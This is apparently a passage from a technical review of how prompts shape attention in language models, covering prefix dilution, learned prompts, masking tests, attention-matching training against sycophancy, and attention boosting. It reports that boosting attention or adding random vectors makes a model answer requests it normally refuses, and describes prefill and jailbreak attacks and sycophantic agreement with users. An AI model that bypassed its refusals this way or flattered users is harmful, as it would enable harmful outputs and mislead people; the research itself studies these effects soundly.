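| Options first, with option states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% | +6.0 points |
| Options first, then repeated after the passage | 62.8% | +8.2 points |

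The drop of 26.8 points probably overstates how much accuracy depends on attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy with blocking was 12 points lower than with the options-first prompt, even though the blocked options could still receive some information about the passage through the question. Blocking also forces heads to shift their attention to other tokens, in patterns that didn't occur in training, which may itself lower accuracy. Blocking the same amount of attention to unimportant tokens would measure this effect.

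The two gains are better evidence. Copying the option states in the middle and late layers closed about 40 percent of the gap, and repeating the options closed 56 percent. So earlier text had left useful information in later tokens' states. But the copied states change both the keys and the values of the options, so the last token may have attended to a different option or received different information from the same one.

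### Naming the topic in advance

Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, added a short prefix to about 600 prompts on mathematics, formatting and commonsense reasoning. The prefix was either a tag naming the topic or an instruction such as "You are a Math Expert." They measured how much attention the last layer gave to topic words in the prompt, such as "equation" and "integer".

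| Model | Change at the last prompt token | Change at the first generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | About −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | About +0.016 | About +0.016 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama and Qwen rely less on topic words once the prefix has named the topic, while in Mistral the prefix reinforces them. The correlation between these changes and output entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are, was at best weak to moderate in Qwen and smaller in Llama and Mistral.

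The changes may be smaller than they look because Zhang and colleagues left out special tokens, such as the start marker, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The start marker is often an attention sink. If it receives 80 percent of a head's attention, a fall of 0.04 on the rescaled measure is only about 0.008 in the original weights.

*Steering Where to Listen* (2026) describes a similar experiment on models that process audio. A written instruction to focus, placed at the start of the prompt, barely changed the share of attention on the audio in any layer. Adding an instruction-derived vector to the hidden states did change it, mainly in the later layers. The measure averages over all heads and all reading tokens, so the written instruction may still have changed where a few heads attend.

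### Dilution

Adding text lowers the attention weights on the old tokens even if none of their scores change, because the new tokens take a share of the softmax. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that a token's weight always falls when the text gets longer and the scores stay the same. If the added text receives a total share $\pi$, each old weight $a_j$ becomes

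$$a'_j = (1-\pi)\,a_j.$$

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new prefix then takes 40 percent of the attention. The original weights fall to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The total variation distance between the two patterns is 0.4, but the ratios between the three original tokens' weights stay the same.

To remove this effect, one can leave out the added tokens and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one:

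$$\hat a_j = \frac{a'_j}{1-\pi}.$$

This gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, so the distance is zero. If the weights after adding the prefix had been 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12, rescaling would give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then 10 percent of the attention among the old tokens would have moved from the first to the second, which dilution could not explain. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses the same rescaling in a proof that compares runs with prompts of different lengths.

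The falls in Llama and Qwen could be due to dilution alone, with the prefix drawing attention proportionally from all the other tokens. If the topic words had 20 percent of the attention and the prefix took 20 percent of the total, the topic words' share would fall by 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.16. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights over all the visible tokens, but these apparently included the prefix, so the rescaling doesn't remove the dilution. They also tried a meaningless tag of similar length, which hardly changed how evenly the hidden states' activity was spread. Measuring attention to the topic words with this tag added would help test whether dilution explains the falls.

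Mistral's rise could partly come from the prefixes. The instruction for commonsense questions includes "choose", "most" and "option", which are on the list of topic words, so counting them would raise the total without any change in attention to the original prompt. Dilution can't explain the rise, because it only lowers weights.

Rescaling doesn't correct for the change in token positions in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position, so a prefix gives every later token a different starting state. Models that encode only the distance between tokens avoid this problem because a prefix leaves the distances within the old text unchanged. Rescaling also discards a real effect, since a head that gives 40 percent of its attention to a prefix passes on less information from everything else. A complete report would give both the prefix's share of attention and the rescaled change among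 the old tokens.

Dilution also works against an early instruction as the text after it grows. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem* shows that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, a prompt of $P$ tokens can receive at most

$$\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+i}$$

of the attention from a token $i$ positions after it. With equal scores, a 20-token instruction gets 1 percent of the attention after 2,000 more tokens. But if scores can range from −3 to 3, the formula gives a limit of about 4, which is no limit at all because a share can't exceed 1. A head whose queries match the instruction's keys well can therefore keep attending to it over a long text.

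### Learned prompts and written instructions

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, to label offensive comments. All three leave the model's own parameters unchanged.

- **A rewritten instruction.** An automated search called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the text of the instruction. The result had about 1,850 tokens.
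- **Prompt tuning.** Training finds vectors to place at the input, like embeddings of words that don't exist.
- **Prefix tuning.** Training finds additional keys and values for every attention layer.

When there were 20 learned input vectors, the last prompt token's attention to them peaked at 25 percent in layer 7 and fell to 2 percent in the last layer. This fits Pola and Balasubramanian's experiments, where, above the onset layer, the answer no longer depended on the instruction word's state. By the middle layers, the other tokens may already contain the information from the learned vectors, making further attention to those vectors unnecessary.

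With 500 learned keys and values per layer, attention to them rose from 52 percent in the first layer to 94 percent in the last, and attention to the written instruction fell to 3 percent. Much of this is due to length, because 500 positions added to a prompt of about 150 tokens would get 77 percent of the attention if all the scores were equal. The two measurements also differ in the number of vectors and the training run, so they don't show which method attracts more attention.

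In the rewritten instruction, attention in layers 12, 19 and 25 went mainly to the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about the answer's format, with little going to the detailed criteria in between. This agrees with the scores, because 85 percent of the rewritten instruction's advantage disappeared when Aleksandrov and colleagues ignored the order of the labels in the answer. The criteria may still have had an effect, since their content could have reached later tokens indirectly.

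### What masking can show

Aleksandrov and colleagues also blocked attention to the added context. With the learned vectors, accuracy fell back to its original level. With the rewritten instruction, it fell to slightly below the accuracy of the original instruction. The gains therefore depended on attention to the added context.

If the mask covers every layer, this test couldn't have come out very differently, because blocking all attention to the added context amounts to deleting it. Masking only some layers would be more informative. If the learned input vectors have had their effect by layer 10, blocking attention to them from layer 11 on should hardly change the result, while blocking it in the earlier layers should remove the gain.

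*Instruction Anchor* (2026) describes a more selective test in models that have to choose between kinds of input. Some words in the instruction specify which input to follow, and others specify the answer's format. Cutting attention between the input cues and the words specifying the input substantially reduced compliance, while cutting attention between the cues and the format words had little effect. The result was the same when the two groups of words swapped places and when a longer general instruction was added to the prompt, so position or a general disturbance can't easily explain it.

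### Why drift is not a mechanism

Aleksandrov and colleagues call changes in hidden states "drift". To test whether a prompt works by producing these measurable changes, they added padding, which made the prompt longer but gave no help with the task.

| Added context | Cosine similarity to the original state, layer 18 | Part of the change shared by all examples, layer 6 | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
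| Rewritten instruction | 0.90 | 96% | Better |
| Prompt tuning | 0.83 | 97% | Better |
| Prefix tuning | 0.50 | 98% | Better |
| Padding | 0.96 | 95% | Worse |

The third column gives the share of the squared change that comes from the average over all examples. A high value is weak evidence that the prompt adds a consistent "task direction", because padding produced nearly the same value. The size of the change also doesn't show whether a prompt is useful. Padding changed the states least and made the answers worse. The rewritten instruction improved the answers but changed the states only slightly more than padding did.

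Aleksandrov and colleagues confirmed directly that the average change wasn't responsible for the gains. They added it to the last prompt token's state, scaled to 5, 10 or 20 percent of that state's length. For both the rewritten instruction and prefix tuning, this recovered about 2 percent of the gain on average, no more than adding a random vector of the same length.

Copying each example's own change worked much better. At layer 20, it closed 92 percent of the gap in next-token probabilities between the rewritten instruction and prompt tuning, and 83 percent of the corresponding gap for prefix tuning. The useful part of the change therefore depended on the comment the model was reading. But layer 20 is near the end of the network, so the copied state may already have contained much of the answer.

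Some of the shift in attention after an added instruction would follow any added text, because even padding takes attention from other tokens and changes their queries and keys. The attention profiles for the three methods don't include a padding profile for comparison, so they can't show how much of the attention was specific to the task.

### Training attention to ignore a user's opinion

A prompt can also push a model towards an answer without instructing it. If a user writes "I think it's (B)" before a multiple-choice question, many models become more likely to answer B, even if B is wrong. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

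Gautam and colleagues trained models to keep their attention the same whether or not the prompt includes such an opinion. The original model receives the plain question, and a copy with small trainable adapters receives the version with the opinion. Without using correct answers, training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights, averaged over heads, layers and the tokens that both prompts share.

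They measured how much more often a model gives the suggested answer when the user suggests it. On new questions, the results were:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 points | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 points | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 points | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.2 points | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9 points | 0.4 |

Accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed, so the models hadn't become worse at answering in general. The effect carried over only weakly to a different test of sycophancy. Average agreement with the user fell from 90 to 84 percent on that test, where 50 percent would mean no sycophancy.

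Matching attention changed behaviour, but this doesn't establish that altered attention weights caused the sycophancy. The adapters also changed the matrices that produce the values, so the trained models could pass on different information with the same weights. Training the models to match hidden states instead worked about as well on the same questions and also brought the attention patterns closer together, so similar attention may be partly a by-product of similar hidden states. In Gemma 3 4B, blocking the change that training made to the residual stream at a middle layer removed nearly all of the effect.

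The method failed when there was no suitable plain prompt to match. Gautam and colleagues rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers 20 times in a row and rated how distressed its replies sounded. On everyday requests, attention training raised the share of highly distressed replies at the end of the conversation from 62 to 85 percent. Most of the conversation had no counterpart in the plain prompt, so the training gave the model little information about what a calm reply should look like.

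The method also can't work when the added text comes after the shared text. In some attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help with a harmful request. These words don't change the attention weights within the request, so there is no divergence to reduce.

In a separate experiment, the same group placed harmful requests inside text designed to make Llama, Mistral and Qwen models comply. This text consistently drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The shift may still be necessary for compliance, but it wasn't sufficient.

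### Boosting attention to an instruction

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, changed the attention weights directly. Their method, InstABoost, adds a constant $B$ to the score of every instruction token in all heads and layers. If the instruction's share of a head's attention was $p$, it becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^B}{p\,e^B + 1 - p}.$$

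A share of 10 percent rises to 25 percent when $e^B = 3$ and to 68 percent when $e^B = 19$. If a longer prompt has cut an instruction's share from 10 to 5 percent, a boost with $e^B = 2.1$ restores it.

The InstABoost paper tested Llama 3 8B on 15 tasks and chose the strength of the boost on separate examples. The table compares InstABoost with two older methods, PASTA and SpotLight. In selected heads, PASTA reduces attention to everything outside the instruction. SpotLight enforces a minimum share of attention for the instruction in every head.

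| Type of task | Instruction only | InstABoost | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 79.0% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 88.0% | 82.3% | 92.7% |
| Answering requests it normally refuses | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Answering questions correctly | 62.5% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |

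The emotion tasks give the clearest evidence that attention to an instruction can cause compliance. The text is the same in every column, and in the first layer the boost changes only the attention weights. All later differences in hidden states and output come from that change and the boosts in later layers. All three methods did better than the instruction alone.

The large gain on requests that the model normally refuses is harder to interpret, because adding a random vector to the hidden states, with no boost to attention, succeeded in 82.5 percent of these cases. Refusal in this model seems easy to disrupt, so the boost may have worked partly as a general disturbance. Adding the same constant to an equal number of tokens outside the instruction would test this.

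More attention to the instruction had no clear effect on toxic language or correct answers, so the results also don't show that models usually fail to follow instructions because they attend too little to them. Both may depend on the model's knowledge or on how it uses the instruction after processing it.

Too much attention to an instruction can make the answer worse, because the extra attention comes from other tokens, including the user's question. In one example, the instruction was to sound sad, and the user asked the model how it would define art. When SpotLight kept attention to the instruction at 20 percent or more, the model gave a mournful definition. When the minimum was 40 percent, the model described its sadness and never mentioned art.
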